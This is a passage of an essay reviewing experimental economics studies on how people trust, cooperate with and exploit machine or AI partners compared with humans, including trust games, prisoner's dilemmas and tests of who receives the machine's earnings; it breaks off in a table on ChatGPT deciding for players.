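Trustors facing the robot alone sent slightly more money than trustors facing a person, even though they had nobody to be generous to and no reason to feel guilty about keeping the money. If generosity is an important reason for trusting, as Kovacs and colleagues' results suggest, trustors facing the robot alone should have sent less.

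Schniter and colleagues had predicted that people would invest as much with the robot as with a human. They argue that trustors want both to make money and to learn how trustworthy other people are. Because the robot copied real human returns, investing with it taught participants as much about people as investing with a human did.

Curiosity might well explain why someone sent something, but not why they sent $6. A trustor sees one return whether they send $1 or $10, so a curious person could send much less and still see a return. Houser and colleagues' results are more direct evidence against curiosity as the explanation. Their trustors saw the record of human returns before deciding, so they had little to learn from a computer that drew on the same record. They still sent it about half of their money, roughly what informed trustors sent to a human.

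Another possibility is that two effects cancelled out. The robot alone removes both generosity, which is a reason to send money, and the fear of betrayal, which is a reason to keep it. With the robot that has a beneficiary, someone can still gain but nobody can betray the trustor. If both motives were strong, people should have sent this robot more money than either of the other trustees. They sent it 7 cents more than the robot alone and 17 cents more than the human. The true differences could each be as large as about $1, so modest effects may still have cancelled out, but large ones are unlikely.

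Houser and colleagues also found that adding a recipient made no detectable difference to investment with a computer. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, adding a recipient barely changed the odds people demanded from the urn. However, 28% of participants in the condition with a recipient accepted odds below the break-even point, perhaps out of generosity.

A simpler explanation is that the game itself encourages people to invest. Participants have just received $10 from an experimenter, the instructions focus on sending it, and sending about half is an easy compromise when the likely profit is close to zero. Someone might do the same whether the return depended on a stranger, a robot or a draw from an urn. If so, much of the average investment in a trust game has little to do with the partner, and equal investment is weaker evidence of equal trust than it appears. Equal investment does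 show that the robot label didn't put people off. Trustors made themselves as vulnerable to the robot as to a person, which is what behavioural trust means here, but they may have had different reasons.

### Learning from repeated investments

In a one-shot game, trustors can't act on their gratitude or anger. Schniter and colleagues suggest that if they could, they would stay longer with an unreliable robot than with an unreliable person, because the robot would make them less angry. The researchers also suggest that trustors would build stronger partnerships with reliable people than with reliable robots, because people would make them more grateful.

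Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, provide some evidence on both predictions. Their 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six trustees, labelled as humans or AI. A program made all the trustees' decisions and returned money with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, which participants had to discover. They were equally willing to invest with humans and AI at the start, but invested more often with AI as the rounds went on.

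The difference arose because participants were less likely to stop investing after losing money to an AI than after losing it to a supposed human. After a successful investment, the partner's label had no effect. The results therefore supported the first of Schniter and colleagues' predictions but not the second, at least over 20 rounds.

Tan and colleagues also fitted a reinforcement learning model, which describes how a person updates an expectation after each result:

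new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation).

In the fitted model, participants learned more slowly from losses to AI than from losses to humans, and equally fast from gains. For example, someone might expect a 50% chance of getting money back and then lose three times in a row. If returns count as 1 and losses as 0, an illustrative learning rate of 0.4 would lower that expectation to about 11%, while an illustrative rate of 0.2 would lower it only to about 26%. In the model, participants' choices with AI also depended less on what they expected, which Tan and colleagues interpret as exploration.

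Participants may have forgiven AI, but they may also have been less attentive to what it did. Investment in supposed humans fell faster when those partners returned money less often, while the return rate had no significant effect on how investment in AI changed over time. Continuing to invest in a partner that rarely repays can lose money. If a trustee repays a quarter of the time, investing is profitable only if each repayment is more than four times the investment, which is impossible in a standard game where the experimenter triples the money.

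Wu, Paeng and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making*, studied how trust recovers after a single betrayal. In each of 16 rounds, two players entrusted between 1 and 10 coins to each other, then decided whether to keep the partner's coins or return them doubled. The partner was always the same program, labelled either "human" or "robot", and it kept the coins in round eight even if both sides had cooperated until then. The 230 online participants initially entrusted about 5 coins under either label. Just before the betrayal, the amount had reached 7.2 with the "robot" and 6.8 with the "human", and afterwards it recovered faster with the "robot". Participants returned their partner's coins about equally often under both labels.

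The difference was small, and the maximum bonus was only 50 cents. Wu and colleagues added waiting times to make the "human" more convincing but left them out for the "robot", so some participants may have been responding to the difference in speed. A laboratory version with 32 students and a physical robot showed similar trends in entrustment, but no significant difference.

The label had even less effect in a longer game. In *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (Collins and Juvina, 2021), participants divided 40 points between themselves and three trustees in each of 120 rounds, and the experimenters multiplied every investment by four. For the first 70 rounds the trustees, which were all programs, returned three times what they had received. After that, they returned only enough for participants to break even. Whether participants believed they were playing with people or computers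 had no overall effect on how much they invested. After the change, investment in supposed computers fell slightly more slowly, but Collins and Juvina doubt that this tiny effect is robust, partly because earlier work had found trust in humans to be more resilient. They also excluded 11 of their 44 participants for erratic play, which left too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Where participants kept investing with a machine for longer than with a person, they may not have trusted the machine more. In a repeated game, refusing to invest after a loss can be a way to punish the partner or to make them behave better next time. Neither motive makes much sense with a program that participants think will carry on regardless. Participants could therefore have the same expectations of a human and an AI after a loss, but stop investing only with the human. Experimenters could test this by telling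 participants that the human trustee had chosen all 20 returns in advance. If participants were withholding money to influence the person, they should then keep investing with the human for as long as they do with the AI.

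## Taking advantage of a partner expected to cooperate

Trustors send machines about as much money as they send people, but trustees may be less willing to repay a machine. According to Yasseri and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly found a "machine penalty", meaning that people cooperate less with partners identified as artificial.

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect and want to protect themselves. Or they might expect it to cooperate, but defect because that earns them more. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested which explanation is right in *Algorithm exploitation*. They call the second one algorithm exploitation, meaning that people expect a machine to cooperate and take advantage of it more often than they would of a human.

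In a prisoner's dilemma, a distrustful player and an exploitative player both defect, so their choices look the same. Karpus and colleagues therefore also asked participants to predict what their partner would do. If distrust explains the machine penalty, fewer people should predict cooperation from an AI than from a human. If exploitation explains it, the predictions should be similar, and people who predict cooperation should defect more often when the partner is an AI.

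The nine experiments had 1,975 participants, all American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Each played one game once and earned $0.50 plus a bonus of up to $2. In the first four experiments, the instructions called the AI "software that makes its own choices" and said its developers wanted it to be as sensitive as people are to the outcomes of its decisions. The program cooperated at the same rate as human participants in the same role. The researchers did not pay for correct predictions, because participants might then have used their predictions as insurance, for example by cooperating and betting that the partner would defect.

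### Trusting an AI and repaying one

In the first experiment's trust game, the trustor could either end the game, which gave both players 30 points (60 cents), or trust the trustee. The trustee could then honour that trust, which gave both players 70 points, or take 100 points and leave the trustor with nothing.

Let p be the probability that the trustee honours the trust. Trusting is worth 70p points on average and ending the game is worth 30, so a trustor who cares only about expected money should trust if

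70p > 30, which means p > 3/7, or about 43%.

Trustors trusted humans 74% of the time and AI 78%. Of those facing a human, 56% predicted that the trustee would honour their trust, compared with 55% of those facing an AI. Among those who predicted betrayal, 23 of the 43 facing a human and 31 of the 46 facing an AI trusted anyway. Even a selfish trustor could reasonably do this, since someone who puts the chance of repayment at 45% would predict betrayal but still expect to gain by trusting.

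Trustees honoured a human's trust 75% of the time but an AI's only 34% of the time. With about 75 trustees in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly 27 to 56 percentage points. Distrust cannot explain the difference, because the trustees already knew that their partner had trusted them. They also had not expected worse from the AI, since 83% had predicted that it would trust them, compared with 79% for a human partner.

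At a repayment rate of 34%, the AI earned an average of about 24 points by trusting people, less than the 30 it would have earned by ending the game. A programmer who wanted it to earn as much as possible would have made it stop trusting people.

### Games with simultaneous choices

In the next three experiments, both players chose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got nothing.

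In the game of chicken, players got 70 points each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 20. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q can expect 20 + 50q points from cooperating and 100q from defecting, so a selfish player should cooperate only when q is below 40%.

Someone who expects a machine to defect has more reason to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but more reason to cooperate in chicken. Participants cooperated less with AI in both games.

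| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, trustor | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, trustee | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Among participants who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. In the game of chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%. This pattern is what we would expect if people exploit AI partners, but the evidence is much weaker than for trustees. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and got p-values between 0.025 and 0.03. With two-tailed tests, all of these p-values would be just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

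Participants might also have defected because they wanted to beat the machine, since defecting on a cooperator can put a player ahead of the partner as well as earn that player more points. The stag hunt separates these motives. In that game, each player earned 100 points if both cooperated, while a defector earned 50 whatever the partner did. A player who defected on a cooperator therefore finished 50 points ahead of the partner but earned 50 fewer than by cooperating.

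Few people made that sacrifice. Seven of the 79 participants who expected the AI to cooperate defected, compared with two of the 82 who expected a human to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues attribute the small difference to participants' lower confidence in their predictions about the AI. A desire to beat machines could explain a few defections in the other games, but not the 41-point gap among trustees.

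The results also differ from how people treat members of other social groups. In earlier experiments with the same games, people cooperated less with outsiders because they expected less cooperation from them. Karpus and colleagues' participants expected about as much cooperation from AI as from humans.

### Changing the description and the game

The equal expectations might have come from the instructions, which made the AI sound like a person. Experiments five to eight tested this by giving half the participants a shorter description that did not mention how the AI reasoned. The other half read that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Participants still expected the AI to be no less cooperative than a human, and trustees exploited it under both descriptions.

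In the game of chicken, however, participants cooperated more than in the original experiment. Karpus and colleagues think exploitation had weakened somewhat, and people had become more averse to risk and more willing to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic. All 636 participants in these four experiments faced an AI, so the researchers had to compare them with people who had faced a human a year earlier.

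The final experiment tried to make the partner's kindness unmistakable. In an ordinary trust game, a selfish trustor may trust simply because they expect to profit, so a trustee may feel that they owe the trustor nothing. The researchers designed a game with three decisions to remove this excuse:

1. The first player either ends the game or lets it continue.
2. The second player either ends it, securing $1, or lets it continue, which can earn them $1 at most.
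3. The first player either splits the money, giving each player $1, or takes $2 and leaves the second player with nothing.

A second player who continues has nothing to gain and could lose $1. First players split the money 43% of the time (21 of 49) when a human took that risk, but only 22% of the time (11 of 51) when an AI did. At the start, 91% of first players had let the game continue with an AI and 86% with a human, which suggests most expected some kindness from either partner. The difference in splitting is about half as large as the difference among trustees in the first experiment, and much less certain because the groups are small.

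### Guilt as an explanation

First players who took the $2 felt significantly less guilty when they took it from an AI. *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had reached a similar conclusion. The result also fits Schniter and colleagues' finding that trustors felt guilty about sending little money only if a person stood to lose by it.

Economists often model guilt as a cost that people pay when they disappoint someone. Suppose a trustor expects to earn e points on average, and the trustee's guilt costs g points for each point of the trustor's disappointment. In the trust game, taking 100 points instead of 70 gains the trustee 30 points but costs them ge points in guilt, so the trustee honours the trust if

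ge > 30.

A trustor who trusts in order to earn more must expect more than 30 points, since they could have had 30 by ending the game. A trustee who minds the trustor's disappointment as much as their own loss (g = 1) should therefore always repay. If the trustee believes that an AI cannot be disappointed, they feel no guilt, and taking the 100 points is the better choice.

The emotion ratings give this account some support. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues report that Americans who took advantage of a cooperative partner in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma rated their guilt, on a scale from 0 to 6, at an average of 1.5 when the partner was human and 0.7 when it was an AI.

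These averages probably understate the difference in guilt. People who feel guilty easily tend not to exploit humans, so the trustees who did were probably less prone to guilt than most. Many more trustees exploited the AI, and they must have included some who would have repaid a human. If people felt equally bad about exploiting either partner, the trustees who exploited the AI should have reported more guilt on average, but they reported less.

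Participants rated their guilt after seeing the outcome, so the ratings cannot show that the prospect of guilt caused anyone to cooperate. Other motives would produce the same choices. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, for example, people also dislike being ahead of others. A trustee who puts a weight of at least 0.3 on being ahead would give up 30 points to avoid being 100 points ahead of a person. This motive would not apply to a machine partner if nobody receives the machine's points.

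Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people may reciprocate when a partner resists temptation. They may think that a person who cooperates has given up some self-interest, whereas a machine has only followed its programming. Participants who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give their own interests as a reason, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to mention mutual benefit.

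### The United States and Japan

If people exploit machines because they don't feel guilty about it, those who do feel guilty should exploit them less. The study in Japan by Karpus and colleagues partly tests this. In 2021 they recruited 600 people through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing Japan to play translated versions of the American trust game and prisoner's dilemma for similar payments. They then compared the results with the American data they had collected in 2019.

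| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustors who trusted | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trustees who repaid | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Trustees in Japan repaid the AI much more often than American trustees did. They also felt guiltier when they exploited it, with an average guilt rating of 2.5 compared with 0.7 in the United States. Exploiters in Japan reported similar feelings about human and AI partners on all six emotions measured.

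Karpus and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. Japanese trustees repaid the AI 10 percentage points less often than they repaid humans. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from about 27 points less repayment to about 5 points more. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed across the two games.

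There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan. The difference between the countries was clear among trustees (p = 0.006). In the prisoner's dilemma, it could have been due to chance, although Japanese participants cooperated at almost the same rate with both kinds of partner.

The pandemic began between the two studies, so some of the difference could reflect timing instead of nationality. This probably isn't the main explanation for the trustees' behaviour, since Americans still exploited the AI in the trust game when Karpus and colleagues repeated it in 2020. The samples also came from different websites, and the researchers use "culture" to mean only the country where participants live.

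Even if the difference is cultural, its source is unclear. One survey found that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to believe robots can feel emotions, and more willing to treat robots as targets of moral judgement. But a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan view robots less positively than people in Western countries do. Japanese participants may also have cared more about their reputation, or have been more likely to imagine a person who would benefit from the AI's points. The experiment did not measure any of these possible causes.

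### Male and female machines

Some machine partners have names, voices or other signs of gender. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) studied whether gender changes how people treat them. Their 402 British participants played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different partner, for the same points as in the American experiment. In eight games, a label identified the partner as a human or an AI and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender. The researchers told participants that each bot had picked its gender after its training. A computer chose every partner's move at random, even when the label said the partner was human.

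| Partner's label | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62% | 55% |
| Male | 39% | 40% |
| Non-binary | 53% | 48% |
| No gender | 49% | 49% |

The partner's gender mattered far more than whether the partner was a machine. Participants cooperated with female humans 23 percentage points more often than with male humans, and with female AI 15 points more often than with male AI. Across all genders, they cooperated with humans 3 points more often than with AI (50.7% compared with 47.8%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between human and AI partners was significant only for partners labelled female (p = 0.038), which is weak evidence with four labels to compare.

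Participants' predictions suggest that they defected on humans and AI for different reasons. Of those who defected on a human, 30% had predicted that the partner would cooperate, compared with 41% of those who defected on an AI. Defecting on a partner expected to cooperate made up about 15% of all choices with humans and 21% with AI, while defecting on a partner expected to defect made up about 35% with humans and 31% with AI.

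Exploitation is better measured by how often people defect when they expect cooperation than by the share of defectors who expected cooperation, because that share also rises when people become more optimistic about their partner. People who expected an AI to cooperate must have defected at least 31% of the time, even if everyone who cooperated with an AI expected it to do the same. The rate with humans could be as high only if more than a third of the people who cooperated with humans expected them to defect. That seems unlikely, because at least 73% of cooperators expected cooperation under each gender label. People therefore probably did exploit AIs more often than they exploited humans.

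The difference between how often people exploit humans and AI may partly reflect what they are willing to admit. Someone who defects on a human can justify the choice by claiming they expected the human to defect too, and may see no need for this excuse with an AI. Researchers would then undercount the exploitation of humans. Trustees can't use this excuse, because they choose after seeing what their partner did.

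Bazazi and colleagues suggest that gender labels made the AI seem more human and so raised cooperation with it, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Participants may also have doubted that they were meeting so many real people in quick succession. A minority of participants may account for much of the difference in cooperation. Men cooperated with humans 48% of the time and with AI 43% of the time, while women's rates were 53% and 52%.

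According to the paper's abstract, people also distrusted male AI more than male humans. The results suggest the opposite, since defection by people who expected their partner to defect was most common against male humans.

### One-shot and repeated games in Spain

Four economists at Jaume I University in Spain compared single games with repeated ones. In an early version of this research, *The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation* (2021), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues trained an AI to imitate people's choices in previous sessions. Unlike Karpus and colleagues, they gave participants a financial reason to report their expectations honestly. Participants initially expected similar cooperation from the human and the AI. But in the repeated games, 60% to 80% cooperated with humans and only 20% to 40% with the AI. Participants also explained their choices less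 emotionally when they played the AI, and the researchers concluded that participants lacked empathy for the machine and did not fear it.

In *Exploiting the machine* (2025), the same economists studied games with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. Participants were as likely to cooperate with this agent as with a human in one-shot games, but less likely to do so in repeated ones. They were also more likely to defect on the agent when they expected it to cooperate.

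Having a human behind the agent may have reduced the penalty but did not remove it. The gap in repeated games is harder to interpret than one in a single game, because repetition itself could produce a gap that a single round would not show. People may cooperate early on to encourage their partner to do the same, which makes less sense if they think an AI will follow its program regardless. Goodwill might also grow more slowly over several rounds with a machine than with a person.

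The Spanish one-shot games showed no gap, which casts more doubt on the American prisoner's dilemma result. Karpus and colleagues found a borderline difference of 13 percentage points in the United States and none in Japan, and Bazazi and colleagues found a difference of 3 points in Britain. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, also found no clear difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that followed a group game, although they introduced the partner only as another member of the group.

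The penalty was much larger among American trustees, perhaps because trustees know that their partner has cooperated. A player in a prisoner's dilemma may defect out of fear as well as greed, and fear leads people to defect on humans too. Whether the partner is labeled human or machine can therefore make less difference in that game.

### Whether "exploitation" is the right word

Exploiting someone usually means taking unfair advantage of them, which requires a victim. In the first American experiments, the instructions did not mention anyone who would receive the AI's points. A trustee who took 100 points instead of 70 gained 60 cents, and as far as they knew, nobody else lost anything. Even a very generous person could make that choice and still repay a human every time.

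On this reading, people apply the same values to both partners and respond sensibly to a difference in who benefits. Karpus and colleagues accept that it may often be rational to have no qualms about exploiting an AI without feelings. The 34% of trustees who repaid the AI are then harder to explain. They may have acted out of habit, imagined an owner who would receive the money, or thought repayment was right whoever the partner was.

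The word can also describe the structure of the choice without implying that the machine has feelings. One player takes a risk that could benefit both, and the other uses it to earn more, leaving the first worse off than if they had not taken the risk. This matters even if the machine has no interests, because its designers can respond. If they programmed the AI to stop trusting humans, both players would get 30 points, and the trustees who would have repaid it would each earn 40 points less than if it had trusted them.

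The idea that people exploit machines because it harms nobody also depends on the machines in the experiments benefiting nobody, and Karpus and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to build such machines. American trustees still took advantage of the AI when its earnings went to an institution, which suggests that the lack of a victim is not the whole explanation, although people may not feel much sympathy for an institution. The Spanish results also suggest this, because the agent in that study played for a human.

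It is therefore reasonable to call the behaviour "exploitation", but unfair to criticise participants for it when they had no reason to think that anyone would lose money. The criticism is fairer outside the laboratory, where the behaviour may harm people who are out of sight. For example, a driver who refuses to let an empty self-driving taxi into traffic may delay the person waiting for it.

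## Who receives the machine's earnings

If people give less to machines, they may simply dislike giving up money when nobody benefits. They might give just as little to a human whose earnings the experimenter was going to cancel. Experimenters can test this by varying whether anyone receives the machine's earnings.

### One gift under three rules

Suppose a player has $10 and a machine partner has nothing. The player can send the machine $3, which the experimenter doubles, leaving the player with $7 and the machine with $6. The experimenter might tell the player that another participant receives the machine's money, say that nobody does, or not mention it.

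A selfish player keeps the $10 whoever receives the machine's earnings. An altruistic player who values someone else's dollar at 60 cents gives $3 if another participant receives them, because keeping $7 while the other person gets $6 is worth 7 + 0.6 × 6 = $10.60 to the player. If nobody receives them, the player would lose $3 by giving and so keeps the $10.

When another participant benefits, an inequality-averse player in Fehr and Schmidt's model with a weight of 0.4 on being ahead values keeping the money at 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 6 and giving at 7 − 0.4 × 1 = 6.6, so this player also gives. When nobody benefits, the player isn't ahead of anyone and prefers $10 to $7.

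If the instructions don't specify whether anyone receives the machine's earnings, the choice depends on the probability p that somebody does. For both the altruistic and the inequality-averse player, giving has an expected benefit of 3.6p and a cost of 3, so they give only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

| Player | Another participant benefits | Nobody benefits | Instructions don't mention it |
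|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Altruistic | Gives | Keeps | Gives if at least 83% sure that someone benefits |
| Inequality-averse | Gives | Keeps | Gives if at least 83% sure that someone benefits |

In an experiment comparing a human partner with a machine that earned money for nobody, two of these three players would be less generous to the machine, even though none of them has any particular attitude to machines.

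### What earlier experiments told participants

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, read the instructions of 160 experiments with machine partners. In 132 of them, the instructions did not mention what happened to the machine's earnings. Another 14 described the machine as earning the money itself, and five made clear that nobody received it. Only nine named a human beneficiary, who was the algorithm's programmer in two cases and an uninvolved person in seven.

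Researchers still don't treat who receives the machine's earnings as a basic feature of the design. Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, classify experiments by whether the AI is only a label, whether researchers built it for the study, and whether people meet it in its usual setting. Two experiments could match on all of these and still differ in whether anyone receives the AI's money.

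### Six treatments

To find out how much this matters, von Schenk and colleagues ran the same experiment with six sets of instructions. They recruited 1,198 Americans online, 899 of them as decision makers. Each decision maker received one set of instructions and played either a dictator game (about 50 people per set) or a reciprocity game (about 100 per set).

In the dictator game, participants made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which paid them more. The researchers paid out one choice at random. They counted a choice as sharing when participants took the option that paid them less.

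The reciprocity game added an earlier move by the partner, who could either settle for a fixed outcome or let the participant choose between the two divisions. Passing up the fixed outcome was kind in rounds where it was good for the partner and bad for the participant, and unkind in rounds where the reverse was true. Participants decided in advance what they would do if the choice reached them. The machine partners used a model that the researchers had trained to copy the choices of people in the same position.

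The table combines the two games. The last column gives the weight participants put on the partner's money, relative to their own, when they were ahead. A weight of zero means they cared only about their own money.

| Partner, and who received its earnings | Choices to share | Weight on partner's money when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Human, who kept them | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine, uninvolved participant | 24.3% | 0.24 |
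| Machine, its programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine, no information | 14.5% | About 0 |
| Machine, which kept them | 13.4% | About 0 |
| Machine, nobody | 9.4% | About 0 |

People shared significantly more with another human than with any of the machines. They also shared more when the machine had a human beneficiary than when it kept the money or nobody received it (p < 0.01 for each comparison). When people had no information, the amount they shared did not differ significantly from what they shared with a machine that kept its earnings (p = 0.984). In the dictator game alone, naming an uninvolved beneficiary almost doubled sharing compared with giving no information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*.

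The paper's effect sizes don't fit these percentages. It reports a Cohen's d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) of 0.07 for the difference between a fellow human and a machine with an uninvolved beneficiary. With a gap of 5.6 percentage points, that implies a standard deviation of 80 points, but the standard deviation of a percentage can't exceed 50. The raw gaps are a better guide, and they suggest that about a third of the difference between a human partner and a machine with no information (5.6 of 15.5 points) is due to the partner being a machine, and the rest to not knowing that a person will benefit.

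It made no significant difference whether the beneficiary was the programmer, who had done some work for the money, or an uninvolved participant. Participants may have favoured a fellow user of the recruitment site, which would have offset any feeling that the programmer deserved more.

The "programmer" was one of the experimenters, who kept the money for the research budget. Money that nobody received would presumably have stayed in that budget too, so the gifts ended up in much the same place in both treatments. Participants still shared two and a half times as often when the instructions mentioned a programmer, so they were responding to the idea that a person would gain.

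### Being ahead, being behind and repaying

A weight of 0.35 means that someone who is ahead would give up about 53 pence to increase a human partner's earnings by £1. If the partner is a machine that earns money for a human, they would give up about 31 pence. The $3 gift in the example is worth making only if the weight is above one third, so a person with average weights would be barely willing to give it to a human, but would not give it to a machine that earns for a human.

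When participants were behind, they put a weight between −0.12 and 0.04 on the partner's money, regardless of the type of partner. Weights this close to zero mostly mean that they didn't care how much the partner got, though von Schenk and colleagues interpret the result as an equal dislike of falling behind humans and machines.

They also report that reciprocity disappears when a machine has no human beneficiary. With a human partner, a kind move raised the weight participants put on the partner's money by 0.13. An unkind move also raised it, by 0.10, whereas retaliation would have lowered it. As the researchers acknowledge, every partner in this game had been either kind or unkind, so both numbers partly measure a general concern for the partner. The difference, only 0.03, is a better measure of how much participants rewarded kindness.

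Both effects were close to zero or slightly negative when the machine had no beneficiary or participants had no information. The drop was therefore mostly in general concern for the partner's earnings, since there was little reciprocity to begin with. Reciprocity may have been low because participants committed to their choices before learning what the partner had done. Karpus and colleagues' experiments are a better test of repayment because the American trustees already knew that the AI had trusted them.

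The researchers also sorted participants into three types. With a human partner, 73% belonged to a type that disliked being ahead and returned kindness, and 11% to a type the researchers call spiteful. When nobody received the machine's earnings, 55% were in the spiteful group. "Spiteful" is probably too strong a word for most of them, because a selfish person would also take the option that pays more, as would a generous person when a gift would help nobody. Few participants in these treatments gave up money to reduce the machine's earnings.

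### What people assume when told nothing

After playing, participants wrote down what they thought happened to the machine's earnings. Among those with no information, 42% thought nobody received the money and 4% thought the experimenter kept it. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 new people who didn't play. Only 18% thought nobody received the money, while 21% thought it stayed with the experimenter. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001).

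von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players form their beliefs in a self-serving way, because it is easier to keep money from a machine if nobody would have received it. This is plausible, but money that nobody receives normally stays with the experimenter, so the two answers can describe the same thing. Together they account for 46% of the players' answers and 40% of the answers from people who didn't play. The two groups may have agreed fairly closely about where the money went and differed in whether they thought of the experimenter as somebody. Players also gave their answers after choosing, so they may have been justifying a choice that they had made for other reasons.

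If participants aren't told who receives the machine's earnings, the comparison with a human partner isn't neutral. They know a human partner keeps the money, but they have to guess about a machine, and they behave roughly as if no person will benefit.

### Which earlier conclusions survive

People invest about as much with machines as with humans, and this finding doesn't depend on who receives the machine's earnings, since it held whether or not a robot trustee had a beneficiary. People's predictions that an AI will cooperate as often as a human don't depend on it either, because they concern only what the partner will do.

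March's conclusion that people act more selfishly with computer players is harder to interpret. If the studies behind it resemble the 160 that von Schenk and colleagues checked, most participants had no reason to believe that their generosity would help anyone. A generous person who saw no point in giving could have acted the same way as a selfish one.

The size of the machine penalty is uncertain for the same reason. American trustees repaid an AI 41 percentage points less often than a human, but the instructions did not identify who would receive the AI's earnings. If only a third of that gap were due to the partner being a machine, as in the sharing choices, the penalty would be about 15 points. This is a rough guess, because the games differ and people may feel more strongly about betraying trust than about declining to share.

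Some penalty probably remains even when a person or institution receives the machine's earnings. People shared less when a machine was the intermediary between them and the person who gained. This fits earlier results, since Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a penalty with an agent playing for a human, and Karpus and colleagues found one with an AI earning for an institution.

### AI agents that act for people and firms

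Commercial AI agents almost always earn money for somebody. Fu and colleagues mention Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and an agent that haggles for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. An experiment in which nobody receives the machine's earnings is a poor model of either case, and probably exaggerates how selfishly people will treat such agents.

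However, people bargaining with such an agent may not think about its owner. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether they should buy the paid version. Replika, a companion app, encouraged the purchase and described itself as the one who would benefit. ChatGPT answered that the payment wouldn't benefit it personally and didn't mention that OpenAI would earn money. A customer could have either conversation without thinking about the company.

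Telling people who receives an agent's earnings may help its owner in some decisions but not others. Ozkes and colleagues found that people in an ultimatum game were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when an algorithm's earnings went to a human. In Fu and colleagues' bargaining game, a possible human beneficiary made participants more likely to accept an AI's low offers, but it did not make them more generous when they proposed the split. On average, they offered 41.7 of the 100 points to a human, 38.2 to an AI and 38.3 to an AI whose earnings could go to a participant.

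The instructions may have been too indirect to change these offers. Participants read that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but they had to infer that points given to the AI might go to someone else. Most participants understood the payment rule, and many reported that it hadn't strongly affected their decisions. Proposers also have to avoid rejection, so their offers partly reflect what they expect the AI to accept.

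The higher acceptance rate is more convincing, because the payment rule should have lowered it. With a possible beneficiary, participants' own points determined their pay only half the time. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore cost them half as much on average, yet they did so less often. If a small seller's agent makes clear that a person will receive the money, fewer buyers might reject a mediocre offer. A large firm can't count on the same effect, since the beneficiaries in these experiments were mostly individuals much like the participants.

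## When ChatGPT decides for the other player

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions for real participants, who kept whatever it earned them. People still trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted a person, cooperated with it less and offered it less. This suggests that the lack of a human to receive the money doesn't fully explain why people treat machines worse. The lower trust is the most surprising of these results, because people had invested as much with robots as with humans.

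### Five games and three ways to use ChatGPT

About 2,900 people in Britain played five games online: an ultimatum game, a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a coordination game. In the coordination game, two players each pick one of five planets without communicating. They get 5 points each if they pick the same planet and 2 points each if they don't.

In the trust game, each player starts with 5 points. The trustor either keeps all 5 or sends 2, which the experimenter triples, and the trustee then returns anything from 0 to 6 points. The trustor profits if the trustee returns more than 2.

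One player in each pair had ChatGPT's support, and the treatments differed in how that worked.

- In the random treatment, ChatGPT took over the supported player's decision half the time. The other player made two choices, one for each case.
- In the transparent delegation treatment, the supported player chose whether to hand the decision to ChatGPT. The other player again made two choices.
- In the opaque delegation treatment, the supported player could hand over the decision secretly. The other player made only one choice, without knowing who would decide.

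Each treatment also had a personalised version. Supported players answered seven questions about their preferences, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and selfishness or altruism. ChatGPT decided as a person with those preferences would. The researchers had collected its decisions in advance for all 128 possible sets of answers, using a version from January 2023.

Participants played both roles and were not told the results between games. One randomly chosen interaction determined each pair's earnings. Participants earned about £7 an hour for a session of around 17 minutes, so little money depended on any single decision.

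### What participants did

The table combines the random and transparent delegation treatments, in which the same people made a choice for each kind of partner.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the trustee | 74% | 62% |
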